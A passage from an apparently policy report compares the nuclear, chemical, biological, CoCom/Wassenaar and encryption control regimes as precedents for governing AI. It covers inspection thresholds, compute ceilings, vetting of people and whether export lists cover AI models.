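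The fuel bank comes closer to a single control body than anything else in the nuclear system, because one institution both inspects a country and decides whether to supply it. Governments probably accepted it partly because it is very small and meant only as a last resort, so ordinary suppliers lose almost nothing to it.

### Nine nuclear-armed states

In March 1963, when four countries had nuclear weapons, President Kennedy said that 15, 20 or 25 might have them in the 1970s. In 2026, nine do: the five the treaty recognises, plus India, Israel, Pakistan and North Korea. South Africa built six bombs, dismantled them and joined the treaty in 1991. Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine sent the Soviet weapons on their soil to Russia.

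It is hard to say how much of this the NPT achieved. States that did not want the bomb had little reason to refuse the treaty, and those that most wanted the bomb tended to stay out, so members would have built fewer bombs than non-members even if the treaty had no effect. South Korea and Taiwan dropped weapons projects mainly under pressure from the United States, which protected them both. Export controls also tightened over the same decades. Kennedy, who was arguing for a test ban at the time, had a reason to stress the danger. Too few states stayed outside the treaty to allow a fair comparison with similar states inside it.

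Still, the treaty probably helped, because it gave the United States a legal standard to press its allies with and gave the IAEA the right to inspect nearly every country. Both would have been harder to get case by case. The record is consistent with the linked system having slowed the spread of weapons, but it cannot show that the treaty, the inspectors or the suppliers would have done so alone.

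### Lessons for AI and the problem of software

In *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024), Wasil, Barnett and colleagues made the most systematic attempt to apply this experience to AI. They studied five security arrangements, including the IAEA and the START treaties that limited American and Russian nuclear arsenals. For each, they described its purpose, powers and governance, and how members had broken its rules.

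Wasil and colleagues mainly conclude that an agreement needs strong means of verification. The nuclear cases support this, but they also show that inspectors need ways to find what a state has not declared. Inspections of declared sites did not reveal Iraq's programme, and an Iranian opposition group exposed Iran's secret work in 2002. Inspectors also need access to secrets held by the states they inspect, and Wasil and colleagues expect governments to accept intrusion only in proportion to the danger they see. For AI, inspection could mean opening data centres and code to foreigners.

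Voting rules also matter. The IAEA reserves 13 of its Board's 35 seats for states with advanced nuclear technology and elects the other 22 with regional balance in mind. Wasil and colleagues suggest a similar compromise for AI, or a bilateral agreement between the United States and China. They find that bodies that work by consensus tend to deadlock, while a two-party treaty can break down when the parties quarrel over something else. Russia, for example, stopped New START inspections in 2022 and suspended its participation in the treaty the next year, citing Western support for Ukraine.

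They add that members need a reason to join, such as the IAEA's help with peaceful nuclear energy, and that an institution needs enough technical staff to keep up with its subject. They doubt that an agency limited to policing could recruit such people, and Baruch's consultants had the same worry. Enforcement is the weak point because the Security Council may deadlock, and Iran's referral in 2026 fits this well. The five cases were chosen for their relevance, so they cannot prove that any one feature makes an agreement succeed, but they show where agreements have broken down.

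A common objection to the comparison is that nobody can weigh software. Stealing 8 kg of plutonium leaves a plant 8 kg short, but nothing is missing after someone copies a file of model weights. Material accounting therefore cannot work for weights, just as it could not work for the Khan network's digital bomb designs.

It could work for chips and the calculations they perform. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) take this approach in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, a white paper whose authors include a member of PauseAI. They want to limit the compute used to train a model. They mention 10<sup>25</sup> operations as a possible first ceiling, and 10<sup>20</sup> operations per second as the cluster size at which closer scrutiny might begin.

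For AI, the equivalent of conversion time is how long a cluster would take to reach the ceiling. At full speed, a cluster of that size would reach it in 100,000 seconds, or about 28 hours. The 1,000 chips that the company in Kuala Lumpur wanted to buy together perform roughly 10<sup>18</sup> operations per second, so they would need about four months, and longer in practice because chips rarely run at full speed. Monthly inspections would be frequent enough for the small cluster but nearly useless for the large one, which would need continuous monitoring.

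The ceiling would also have to change. The amount of plutonium in a bomb depends on physics and engineering that change slowly, whereas better algorithms keep reducing the compute needed for a given level of ability. Al Ramiah and colleagues concede that any fixed limit would soon be out of date. They propose that a panel of experts revise it regularly, lowering it when tests show that a model has reached a known level of ability with less compute. The panel would have to work much faster than the nuclear suppliers, whose full review of their control lists began in 2010 and took three years to produce 54 amendments.

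## Chemical and biological agents: trade bans tied to inspection, and vetting of people

The Chemical Weapons Convention puts more into one treaty than the nuclear system does. Since 1997 it has banned chemical weapons for all members, with no exempt class of weapon states. It also opens the civilian chemical industry to inspectors and restricts trade with countries that haven't joined. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), in The Hague, carries out the inspections and collects members' trade figures. The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors. But the United States vets scientists individually before they may handle dangerous pathogens, which is a close precedent for access control for advanced AI.

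### Banning by purpose, inspecting by list

Baruch's consultants wanted to outlaw certain operations whatever their purpose. The drafters of the chemical treaty could not do this, because companies make plastics, inks and medicines from many of the substances that go into poison gas. The treaty instead treats a toxic chemical as a weapon if someone makes or keeps it to kill or harm people. Inspectors cannot observe a purpose, however, so their routine work depends on lists. The treaty text, the OPCW's *Chemical Weapons Convention*, has three of these lists, called schedules, which rank chemicals by their use in weapons and by how much industry needs them.

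| | Examples | A site must declare its work above (per year) | Routine inspections start above | Sale to a non-member |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | Sarin, VX, mustard gas, ricin | Any amount, except research and medical laboratories making under 100 g | The same level | Banned |
| Schedule 2 | Thiodiglycol, used in inks and in mustard gas | 1 kg, 100 kg or 1 tonne, depending on the chemical | Ten times as much | Banned since 2000 |
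| Schedule 3 | Phosgene, used in plastics; hydrogen cyanide | 30 tonnes | 200 tonnes | Needs an end-use certificate |
| Other organic chemicals | Thousands of ordinary products | 200 tonnes, or 30 if the chemical contains phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine | 200 tonnes | Free |

A country may hold no more than one tonne of Schedule 1 chemicals, and only for research, medicine or protection against chemical weapons. The US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Annex on Implementation and Verification* sets 48 hours' notice for inspections of Schedule 2 sites, which can last up to 96 hours. Inspectors check records and take samples. Schedule 3 sites get five days' notice and a one-day visit. At both kinds of site, inspectors look above all for Schedule 1 chemicals that should not be there.

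The treaty also protects companies from too many inspections. For Schedule 3 and unlisted chemicals together, the yearly limit for each country is three inspections plus a number equal to 5 percent of its declared sites, capped at 20. A country with 100 such sites can receive at most eight inspections a year, and one with 1,000 sites at most 20.

The treaty's ban covers chemicals that its lists omit. In February 2026 five European governments concluded that the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny had died of epibatidine, a frog toxin that chemists can also synthesise. It is more toxic than VX, according to OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026), and poisoning someone with it breaks the treaty. But epibatidine is not on any schedule, so no factory has to declare it by name. Members can add chemicals, but the process is slow. Russian agents used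 a Novichok nerve agent in Salisbury, England, in March 2018, and the new entries covering that family took effect 27 months later, in June 2020. An AI treaty could likewise ban a harmful use in general terms on its first day, but its inspectors would still need a list of what to look for, and most frontier models stay at the frontier for less time than the Novichok update took.

### What the treaty does to a shipment

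Suppose a buyer in Israel orders five tonnes of thiodiglycol from a German company. Germany must refuse the sale because Israel signed the Chemical Weapons Convention but never ratified it. If the buyer orders phosphorus trichloride instead, a Schedule 3 chemical, Germany may allow the sale once the Israeli government certifies the quantity, the use and the user, and promises that nobody will pass the chemical on.

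The treaty allows the thiodiglycol sale if the buyer is in India, which is a member. Germany and India then each report the sale in their yearly trade figures. If Germany reports five tonnes and India three, the OPCW can ask about the other two. The Indian factory must declare that it uses the chemical, because five tonnes is above the one-tonne threshold for declarations, but this use makes it subject to inspection only if it exceeds ten tonnes.

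A German office, not the OPCW, approves the sale under German law, so the OPCW is not a single control body in the sense used here. But the arrangement is tighter than the nuclear one because the same treaty defines the goods, specifies which countries may not have them, and gives one organisation both the trade figures and the right to inspect. No informal group of exporters has to agree to this link between trade and inspection, and none can waive it for a favoured buyer, as the nuclear suppliers did for India.

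The ban on trade with countries outside the treaty was partly meant to make countries join, and nearly all have. OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Thirtieth Session of the Conference* (2025) lists 193 members and four non-members: Egypt, Israel, North Korea and South Sudan. The trade ban probably helped, though many members had no chemical weapons to give up. Only 131 members have passed all the laws the treaty requires, so a customs officer in one of the other 62 may have no legal power to stop a forbidden shipment.

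### Destroyed stockpiles and an unused power

Eight countries declared a total of 72,304 tonnes of chemical agents, according to NACWC, India's national authority for the Chemical Weapons Convention. They had destroyed all of it by 7 July 2023, when a plant in Kentucky dismantled the last American rocket filled with sarin. No other treaty has eliminated a whole declared class of weapons of mass destruction under inspection.

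The OPCW carried out 200 industry inspections in 39 countries in 2025: 11 at Schedule 1 facilities, 49 at Schedule 2, 10 at Schedule 3 and 130 at plants making other chemicals. It plans 210 for 2026 and 241 for 2027, but its director-general warned in March 2026 that travel costs and poor security might prevent the full programme. Several thousand sites are open to inspection, so most go years without a visit.

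For suspected cheating, the drafters provided a much stronger tool, the challenge inspection, which any member can demand at any place in another member's territory. The accused state gets as little as 12 hours' notice and may not refuse, although it can conceal secrets unrelated to chemical weapons. The OPCW's Executive Council can stop the inspection only if three quarters of its members vote to do so within 12 hours. IAEA inspectors have no comparable right to see undeclared sites.

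No member has ever requested a challenge inspection. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argues that the United States and its allies should have requested one in April 2018, after a chemical attack in Douma, instead of bombing three Syrian sites. Governments may hesitate because the accuser has to explain its suspicion, which can expose a spy or a satellite's abilities, and because the accused state looks innocent if the inspectors find nothing. The OPCW has no authority to open a case by itself. A similar right to inspect data centres could go unused for the same reasons, particularly if only a few intelligence services could tell where to look.

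### Syria

Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013 under threat of American air strikes, after a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people. It declared weapons at 26 locations and gave up about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, which other countries helped to destroy. Inspectors soon doubted that the declaration was complete and listed 26 unresolved questions about it. OPCW investigators later found that the Syrian air force had kept dropping chemical weapons.

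In April 2021 OPCW members voted 87 to 15 to suspend Syria's voting rights, the first time they had punished a member this way. No great power has a veto in the OPCW, so Russia could not block the decision as it could in the Security Council. But the penalty was light, and Bashar al-Assad's government did not change its chemical weapons declaration to the inspectors' satisfaction.

The truth came out only after rebels overthrew Assad in December 2024 and the new government let inspectors into places they had never seen. In May 2026 the OPCW announced the discovery of dozens of undeclared chemical bombs and rockets. Associated Press' *Chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria’s voting rights* (2026) reports that the organisation suspects about 100 further sites. Inspection is difficult even when the government is willing. In January 2026 inspectors went to a base near Aleppo to examine 75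 undeclared cylinders and learned that someone had taken them away a month earlier, reportedly to a scrapyard. Syria regained its vote in July and destroyed 42 of the newly found munitions in August, according to the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *National Statement of the United Kingdom at the OPCW 113th Executive Council*.

For a decade, inspectors suspected that Syria was hiding weapons but could not find them. Combining inspection and trade rules in one treaty did not help, because Syria was a member throughout and the treaty's trade ban applies only to non-members.

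### Why exporters kept their own club

The Australia Group is older than the treaty. In 1984 UN investigators confirmed that Iraq was using chemical weapons against Iran, and it emerged that Iraq had bought many of the ingredients openly from Western companies. Australia called a meeting of exporting states the next year. The group now has 42 member countries plus the European Union and works much like the Nuclear Suppliers Group.

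The group lists items that the treaty does not control. One is hydrogen fluoride, a sarin ingredient that industry uses in huge quantities and that is on none of the treaty's schedules. Others include corrosion-resistant reactors, fermenters and pathogens. The group's members can also refuse exports to buyers in treaty countries they do not trust. Germany could therefore block the German company's sale to India even though the treaty would allow it.

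Iran, China, Pakistan and others have long called this a breach of the bargain. Article XI of the treaty says that members shall not keep restrictions among themselves that are "incompatible with the obligations undertaken" and that impede peaceful trade in chemicals. These countries argue that a country that has given up chemical weapons and opened its factories to inspection has earned the right to buy. The exporters reply that the treaty also forbids them to help anyone make a chemical weapon, so they have to check where their goods go. In 1992 Australia promised on the group's behalf that members would review their controls with the aim of lifting them for countries in full compliance, and the critics say the group never kept this promise.

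The legal argument is close, but Syria's case is strong evidence for the exporters, because joining the Chemical Weapons Convention did not prove that Syria was honest. The critics are right, though, that countries have less incentive to accept inspection if they still cannot buy. India opposed the Australia Group for years and then joined it in 2018, which suggests that some of the resentment was about who writes the control list. A country that accepted AI inspectors in its data centres and was then refused chips would have the same complaint.

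### Clearing people one at a time

None of these rules determines whether a particular person may handle a dangerous substance. In 1995 Larry Wayne Harris, an American with ties to white supremacists, ordered plague bacteria by mail from a commercial collection. Owning them was legal, so prosecutors could convict him only of fraud in placing the order. Congress responded with controls on shipping such agents. After someone mailed anthrax spores to journalists and senators in 2001, killing five people, Congress extended the controls to possession.

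The resulting Select Agent Program covers more than 60 pathogens and toxins. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) run it together with the Department of Agriculture. A university whose microbiologist wants to study plague must go through these steps:

1. The university registers with one of the two agencies. It names the agents, the rooms and an official who answers for compliance, and government inspectors check the laboratory.
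2. The microbiologist sends fingerprints and personal details to the FBI, which searches its databases for legal bars such as a serious criminal conviction, unlawful drug use or suspected links to terrorism.
3. The agency grants or refuses access on the basis of the FBI's findings. An approval lasts up to three years.
4. Plague is on a shorter list of the riskiest agents, so the university must also judge whether the microbiologist is reliable, and keep watching for signs of trouble.
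5. The university may send a culture to another American laboratory only if that laboratory is registered too and the agency has approved the transfer. It must report any theft, loss or release at once.

One restriction depends on nationality. Citizens of countries that the United States lists as sponsors of terrorism cannot get access unless they are US permanent residents. In July 2026 the US government announced that it would take Syria off that list, so a Syrian biologist may become eligible because of a diplomatic decision unrelated to biology.

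The programme is small, with about 230 registered laboratories in the early 2020s, down from about 290 in 2015, and several thousand approved people. It does not cover exports. The university needs an export licence from BIS, which makes its own decision, to send the plague culture to a colleague in Brazil.

The best evidence on cost comes from Dias, Reyes-Gonzalez and colleagues (2010), in *Effects of the USA PATRIOT Act and the 2002 Bioterrorism Preparedness Act on select agent research in the United States*. They counted papers on anthrax and Ebola before and after the rules changed, and used *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, an unregulated bacterium, for comparison. The field grew after 2002, with more papers, authors and collaboration between institutions. But each paper cost roughly two to five times as much, and authors left the field faster than those who worked on *Klebsiella*. The rules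 probably do not explain the whole increase in cost, because Congress sharply increased biodefence funding in the same years, much of it for new buildings and newcomers, and a sudden increase in funding tends to produce fewer papers per dollar.

It is harder to say how much this improved safety, because attacks with pathogens were already very rare before the programme. Background checks can miss dangerous people. The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, an army scientist who worked on anthrax vaccines, sent the anthrax letters, and he kept his access for years under the new rules. The requirement to judge reliability, added in 2012 partly in response to that case, relies on colleagues who see the person every day. A company vetting the remote users of an AI model has no such colleagues to ask.

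### A treaty without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention has been in force since 1975 and has nearly 190 members. Members promise not to develop or hold germs and toxins that have no peaceful justification, and not to transfer them to anyone for use as weapons. The convention has no list of agents, no thresholds and no inspectorate. Its support office in Geneva has a handful of staff. Members have agreed to report yearly on their laboratories, but many fail to do so. The Soviet Union, one of the three sponsors, ran a huge secret biological weapons programme for most of the treaty's first two decades.

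Negotiators spent six years drafting an inspection system for biological weapons, but the United States rejected the text in 2001, saying that inspections would not catch cheats and would expose biodefence work and commercial secrets. Malcolm Dando and Simon Whitby (CBW Magazine, 2025) see little chance of a stronger treaty soon, but argue that any future one will need declarations, visits and inspections like those for chemicals.

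The American objection had some merit. Chemical inspectors rely on measuring tonnages, but a few bacteria in a vial can grow into a dangerous quantity within days, and a vaccine plant can clean its tanks before inspectors arrive. Model weights pose the same difficulty for inspectors.

The Select Agent Program avoids this problem by controlling the few places that keep the germs, but that works only while people can't get them anywhere else. In 2017 a Canadian team reported that it had rebuilt horsepox, a relative of smallpox, for about $100,000 from DNA fragments ordered by post. The smallpox genome is public. Whoever guards the original cannot control a published genome or an open-weight model. The equipment for using a genome can still be controlled, so many companies that make DNA to order now screen their customers and the sequences they request, mostly by choice. For an open-weight model,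 the companies that rent out chips would have to do the screening.

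## CoCom, the Wassenaar Arrangement and the attempt to control encryption

The nuclear and chemical suppliers' groups leave each licence to the exporting state. The older Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom) went further. From 1950 to 1994, the United States and its allies used it to vote on one another's sales to communist countries, and any member could block a sale. CoCom shows what happens when governments try to license exports jointly, though it handled only export control and so was not a single control body. In 1996 its former members, together with Russia and others, set up a much looser group, the Wassenaar Arrangement. Both groups dealt mainly with equipment. Governments also tried to control software, first encryption and later hacking tools, but had much less success.

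### How CoCom worked

Seven countries founded CoCom in November 1949 without signing a treaty, and it had 17 members by 1989. The US Office of Technology Assessment (1979), in *Multilateral Export Control Policy*, doubted that the founders had written anything down. Delegates met secretly in Paris, partly because some governments would have struggled to defend the embargo at home.

CoCom members agreed on three lists, for weapons, nuclear items and industrial goods. They argued mostly about the industrial list, which covered dual-use technology such as computers and machine tools. Members embargoed some of these goods, sold others only up to a set quantity, and sold a third group freely but reported how the buyer used them. The embargo list grew from 86 items in 1949 to 285 during the Korean War, then shrank to 118 by mid-1958 as tensions eased and European members pressed for more trade.

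In 1977, a French company that wanted to sell an embargoed computer to a Soviet factory had to apply to the French government, which could refuse or ask CoCom for an exception. CoCom delegates met every week to consider such requests, and each government reviewed the case at home. In Washington, officials from five departments reviewed it, with the CIA advising. The decision had to be unanimous, and CoCom's rules called for an answer within 18 days, with extensions allowed. If the French company had obtained the computer from the United States under licence, it also needed an American re-export licence, as though it were a US firm.

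CoCom members rarely refused requests for exceptions, turning down 31 of the 1,087 they considered in 1977, and the United States had objected to 30 of those 31. But governments often settled the hardest cases privately or never submitted them. The American reviews were also the slowest, and auditors found that some US officials did not know CoCom had deadlines. Some Europeans suspected Washington of holding up their companies to help its own. *An Assessment of the Multilateral Export Control System* (1987) reports that a panel of the US National Academies looked for evidence that Washington abused the exceptions process in this way and found none.

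Each government enforced the rules through its own law, and CoCom itself could not punish anyone. It had about a dozen permanent staff and a budget of roughly $500,000 a year (Wrubel, 1989, *The Toshiba-Kongsberg Incident*). A member could override a refusal by citing its national interest, though members did this only about 12 times in 30 years.

US aid helped to hold CoCom together at first. In 1949 the aid to Western Europe was worth more than three times the region's total trade with the East, and a 1951 law threatened to cut off any country that broke the embargo. The United States never did so, and by 1955 the trade was worth more than the aid. The allies stayed for decades afterwards, mainly because they, like the United States, saw the Soviet Union as a military threat.

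The unanimity rule made it hard to shorten the list. The National Academies panel thought new controls should need everyone's consent, but saw no reason why removing old ones should. A single objection could keep an item on the list after most members had stopped believing in the control, and those members might then enforce it carelessly. By 1990 some allies were threatening to leave. The Los Angeles Times (1990) reported that the United States, until then almost alone in wanting to keep the existing controls, drafted a compromise to prevent a split.

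### The Toshiba–Kongsberg case

The best-known breach involved machines for making submarine propellers. A smoother propeller is quieter, which makes the submarine harder to track. In April 1981 a Soviet trading organisation with KGB links arranged to buy four milling machines from Toshiba Machine, a Japanese company. Each could cut along nine axes at once, and CoCom banned the sale of machines with three or more independent axes. According to King's College London's *The Toshiba-Kongsberg case* (2014), Toshiba Machine told the Japanese trade ministry that its machines had two. Kongsberg, a Norwegian state-owned company, supplied the computers that controlled the machines and told its own government that the computers were for simpler equipment. Both governments approved the exports. Toshiba Machine sold four more machines in 1983, disguised as drilling equipment.

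CoCom had no inspectors to check the claims. The violation may have been revealed by an employee of a Japanese trading firm who wrote to CoCom, or by American analysts who noticed quieter submarines. When the United States took its evidence to Tokyo in 1986, the Japanese government rejected it, at one point relying on information from Toshiba. *The Toshiba Case* (CIA, 1990), an analyst's personal account, shows that Japan took about a year to admit the breach. Japan then barred Toshiba Machine from exporting to communist countries for a year, and Norway shut down Kongsberg's trading company. Congress added American sanctions in 1988.

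Estimates of the damage to the US Navy are nearly useless because they range from $1 billion to $100 billion. One common figure, $30 billion, rested mainly on the assumption that the United States would have to replace its entire nuclear submarine fleet, which Merton calls hyperbolic in *Cold War Insights for Evidence-Driven Tech Competition Today* (2025). The case is better evidence about licensing. Two national offices each believed a false description from a domestic company, and thirteen other governments had no say because nobody referred the sale to CoCom in Paris.

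### What the embargo achieved and what it cost

The Soviet Union remained a dangerous military rival throughout CoCom's existence, so the embargo could at most have kept it some years behind. *Hard Then, Harder Now* (Lind and Mastanduno 2025) collects the main estimates. In 1978 the Pentagon official in charge of export controls, who had an interest in showing that they worked, credited them with contributing to an American lead of two to five years in electronics. Philip Hanson, who wrote the standard study of Soviet technology imports, concluded more cautiously that the embargo was "probably" an important constraint on Soviet military power.

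The CIA was more doubtful. In 1986 it estimated that the Soviet chip industry was eight to nine years behind the American one, but it judged export controls only "possibly" a cause and put more blame on Soviet management. Merton gives the example of Xerox, which sold the Soviet Union 4,000 photocopiers. A 1975 survey found many of them idle, while 85 percent of design offices still copied drawings by hand. The Soviet Union made so little use of what it could buy that it would probably have fallen behind even without an embargo.

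Soviet diplomats, however, lobbied hard against the controls, which suggests that the controls hurt. The embargo probably delayed Soviet access to some advanced equipment and made it more expensive, but nobody has separated its effect from that of the Soviet economy. The evidence is therefore too weak to support the claim in ChinaTalk's *The Cold War History of Export Controls* that CoCom worked for all practical purposes. The SAIS Observer's *From CoCom to Collapse* (2026) credits what success CoCom had less to its design than to a shared enemy, American economic weight and American control of key technologies.

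The economic cost is almost as uncertain. William Finan, a consultant to the National Academies panel, estimated that national security export controls cost the United States 188,000 jobs and $9.3 billion directly in 1985, or $17.1 billion including knock-on effects, according to the Los Angeles Times' *High-Tech Sale Curbs Found to Sap Jobs, Funds*. A Pentagon official rejected the panel's conclusions, saying that weaker controls would hand American technology to Soviet spies. The Congressional Research Service's *Export Controls* makes a more useful criticism of such estimates. The true cost of a lost sale is normally a fraction of its value, because the workers and capital can usually produce something else. Finan's figures also covered American controls that went beyond CoCom's, so they do not measure what CoCom itself cost.

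The United States also used re-export licences to control what European companies did with American parts, and in the early 1980s it tried to stop those companies from supplying a Siberian gas pipeline. Lind and Mastanduno argue that such pressure caused political crises in the alliance, even though the allies agreed on who the enemy was. They expect similar quarrels over China, which buys far more from American allies than the Soviet Union did and which many of them see as less threatening.

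### What changed in the Wassenaar Arrangement

CoCom closed in March 1994, after the Soviet bloc it targeted had collapsed. The Wassenaar Arrangement took over much of CoCom's control list, but its members no longer made joint decisions on exports.

| | CoCom | Wassenaar Arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| Members | 17, all allied with the United States | 42, including Russia but not China |
| Target | Communist countries | No named country |
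| Who approves the sale of a listed item | All members, for embargoed goods going to the target countries | The exporting state alone |
| What members tell one another | Requests for exceptions, before the sale | Some refusals and sales, mostly afterwards |
| Changes to the list | Unanimous | By consensus |

Under the Wassenaar Arrangement, if Germany refuses to sell a sensitive machine to a buyer, Italy may still sell that buyer a similar one. Italy has to tell the other members only after it has approved the sale. The Nuclear Suppliers Group's rules would require Italy to consult Germany first. Lind and Mastanduno describe Wassenaar as essentially a forum for exchanging information.

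Members still decide jointly what goes on the list, and any one of them can block a change. Russia has been a member from the start. In 2022 and 2023, after it invaded Ukraine and came under Western sanctions, it blocked proposals to add quantum computers, chipmaking machines and other advanced technology. Lind and Mastanduno add that Russia has used the exchange of information to gather intelligence. Expelling Russia would also require consensus.

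Other members have responded by adopting matching national controls. Spain began requiring export licenses for quantum computers with more than 34 qubits (the basic units of a quantum computer) and low error rates, and the Netherlands did the same for some chipmaking equipment. Britain and Canada introduced corresponding rules in 2024. That September, the United States issued its own version, which exempts many exports to countries with equivalent controls. This exemption gives other countries a reason to adopt the same controls without a vote in Wassenaar.

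Matching national rules get round the Russian veto, but they leave a gap wherever a member does not copy them. They are also harder to follow. British officials, for example, declined to explain to puzzled physicists why the limit was 34 qubits. Like Wassenaar, the rules give no government a say over another's licences, so they could not prevent a case like Toshiba's.

### Encryption

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. In 1954 the United States put it on the Munitions List alongside weapons, because almost all the buyers were armed forces. Exporters needed a license from the State Department, and CoCom extended the control to US allies.

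This worked while encryption meant special machines built for governments. Then banks needed it to move money, and academics began to publish research on it in the 1970s. The National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes for the US government, tried to discourage the academics. But it had no legal basis comparable to the laws on atomic weapons research, as *Regulating Contested Reality* in Technology's Stories explains. The academics won public support by taking the dispute to the press.

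In 1991 an American programmer, Phil Zimmermann, released PGP, a free program that gave anyone strong encryption, and copies soon spread abroad. Prosecutors investigated Zimmermann for about three years and brought no charges. The rules treated print and software differently. In 1994 the State Department allowed the export of a textbook on encryption but required a licence for a disk containing code printed in it. In 1997 volunteers in Europe took advantage of this difference by scanning the printed source code of a newer version of PGP and turning it back into a working program.

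Companies were easier to control than individuals because they wanted to sell abroad legally. From 1992 the government let them export programs with 40-bit keys after a quick review. The number of possible keys doubles with each bit, so a 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possibilities, and a 128-bit key has 2<sup>88</sup> times as many. Netscape made a 128-bit version of its browser for Americans and a 40-bit version for everyone else. The 128-bit version was so much trouble to get that most Americans used the 40-bit one too. In 1995 a French researcher broke one of Netscape's 40-bit keys in eight days on about 120 workstations.

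The government also tried key escrow, in which it would allow strong encryption but keep a way to read the messages. In 1993 it proposed the Clipper chip, a device for encrypting telephone calls. Two federal agencies would each hold half of each chip's unique key, and police with legal authority could collect both halves and listen in. The next year Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, showed that users could disable the police access and keep the encryption. Few people bought the chip, and foreign customers had little reason to want a product that let the US government decrypt their calls.

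Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, sued for the right to publish an encryption program without a licence. A federal judge ruled in 1996 that source code is speech protected by the US Constitution, and an appeals panel agreed in 1999. The appeals court withdrew the panel's ruling to rehear the case, but the government changed its export rules before the court decided. In a case brought by Peter Junger, a law professor, another appeals court held in 2000 that the Constitution protects source code. The Supreme Court never settled how far that protection limits export control.

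The US government loosened its controls in steps. In November 1996 President Clinton moved commercial encryption from the Munitions List to the Commerce Department's list. Companies could export 56-bit products if they promised to add a key-recovery system by the end of 1998. In the summer of 1998 a campaign group built a machine for under $250,000 that broke a 56-bit key in less than three days. In 1999 the government dropped the key-recovery condition for 56-bit products. In January 2000 it allowed exports of retail products with keys of any length to most countries after a single review. It also let anyone publish encryption source code online after notifying the government.

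The controls kept strong encryption out of most ordinary products for much of the 1990s, inside the United States as well as abroad, and this probably made the NSA's work easier. But anyone determined to have strong encryption could get PGP, so the controls mostly affected people who weren't trying to evade anyone. Some of the harm outlasted the rules. In 2015, researchers found that attackers could make many websites fall back on the weak export-grade keys, which programmers had never removed.

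### Intrusion software

In December 2013 Wassenaar members added an entry for tools connected with "intrusion software", because companies were selling spyware to governments that used it against dissidents. They defined intrusion software as software designed to avoid detection or defeat a device's protections, and then to take data or run outside instructions. The entry covered the systems for creating, delivering and operating intrusion software, and the know-how for developing it. It excluded the intrusion software itself, since otherwise anyone who crossed a border with an infected laptop might have counted as an exporter.

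Security researchers objected that they use the same methods as the spyware companies. To prove that a program has a flaw, a researcher often writes code that exploits it and sends the code to the program's maker, which may be in another country. When the United States published a draft rule in 2015, Google said it might need thousands of licences. Under the deemed-export rule, a company might even have needed a licence before its engineers could discuss a flaw with a foreign colleague, and criminals could have exploited the flaw while the company waited for approval.

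The US government withdrew the draft and took the issue back to Wassenaar. In 2017 members exempted know-how shared to report flaws or respond to attacks, and narrowed the software entry to tools for commanding and controlling intrusion software. The United States implemented the revised entry in March 2022, more than eight years after the original decision.

Copying was not the main reason spyware kept spreading. NSO Group, the best-known seller, kept its code private and needed the Israeli government's permission for its sales. Israel is not a Wassenaar member but uses the arrangement's control list, and it approved sales to governments that went on to spy on journalists and activists. A licensing office can control code that the seller keeps private if the office is willing to refuse licenses.

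The usual contrast between machines and code is a little too simple, because the important difference is whether a few suppliers still hold the item. Equipment usually stays scarce after a sale, while code stays scarce only until someone publishes or steals it. Sherman (2026), in *Why AI models like Claude Fable and Mythos defy traditional export control*, writes that controls on software and data have done far worse than those on physical goods, and Franceschi-Bicchierai (2026), in *From PGP to Mythos*, describes "very uneven results" with encryption and spyware. The cases support both accounts. Few companies could build a nine-axis milling machine, and the Soviet buyers also needed specialists to install its controls and a five-year service agreement. Members of a supplier group could have withheld any of these, and each refusal would have delayed the buyer. Someone who wanted PGP needed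 only one copy and no further help from its author.

### Whether current lists reach AI

In 2026, Kolja Brockmann of SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, examined whether current control lists cover AI algorithms, training data and models. Most lists have no entry for AI as such, so exporters and officials have to decide whether an AI item counts as "software" or "technology" connected with a listed item, such as a missile or a sonar.

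Software not listed by name is controlled if it was "specially designed or modified" to develop, produce or use a listed item. Technology, which means the information needed to make or use a product, is controlled only if it is "required" to reach the performance that put the item on the list. Governments interpret these tests differently, so one country may require a license for a transfer when another does not.

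Take a company that builds a listed sonar and trains a model to recognise submarines from their sound. Following Brockmann's reasoning, the parts would come out roughly like this:

| Item | Likely result |
|---|---|
| The general learning algorithm | Not controlled, because it has countless other uses |
| Raw sound recordings | Probably not controlled |
| Recordings that the company has selected and labelled by submarine type | Possibly controlled, because the labels reflect the purpose |
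| The trained model | Probably controlled, if it gives the sonar its listed performance |
| A general-purpose model that helped to write the sonar's software | Not controlled by these tests |

The tests in the last row matter most for frontier models. They depend on a model's tie to one particular listed product, and that tie weakens as the model can do more. So a narrow military model may need a licence while a far more capable general one does not. Brockmann warns that trying to license every transfer of widely applicable models would seriously disrupt AI development and trade.

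"Catch-all" controls fill part of the gap by covering unlisted items that are going to a nuclear, chemical or biological weapons programme, or to a military user in a country under a UN arms embargo. But they depend on someone knowing where the item is going. A model usually crosses a border as a file, which no customs officer sees, so officials may have to examine a company's computers afterwards to prove a violation.

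Anything already in the public domain is generally exempt, and so is basic scientific research. The public-domain exclusion makes sense because a licence cannot protect what everyone already has, and because, after Bernstein's case, an American government that tried to license published code could expect a legal challenge. Zeitouni (2022) finds that US export rules do not comprehensively control open-source software. But this means a company may need no licence to lawfully publish a controlled model for the whole world, even though it would need one to send the same model to a single foreign partner. It is also unclear how far the exclusion reaches. The Harvard Law Review article suggests it might have given Anthropic a way out of the June 2026 order, because the US version covers widely disseminated software.

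Brockmann suggests that governments publish guidance on how they apply the two tests, say which uses of AI should trigger a control, and extend military end-use controls to more high-risk destinations. They could also add list entries for particular sensitive systems, such as facial recognition. Governments could start on the first three steps at once because they need no vote. New entries on the Wassenaar list would need Russia's agreement, though Brockmann notes that the European Union could add them to its own list instead.

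## US controls on AI chips and the withdrawn AI Diffusion Rule

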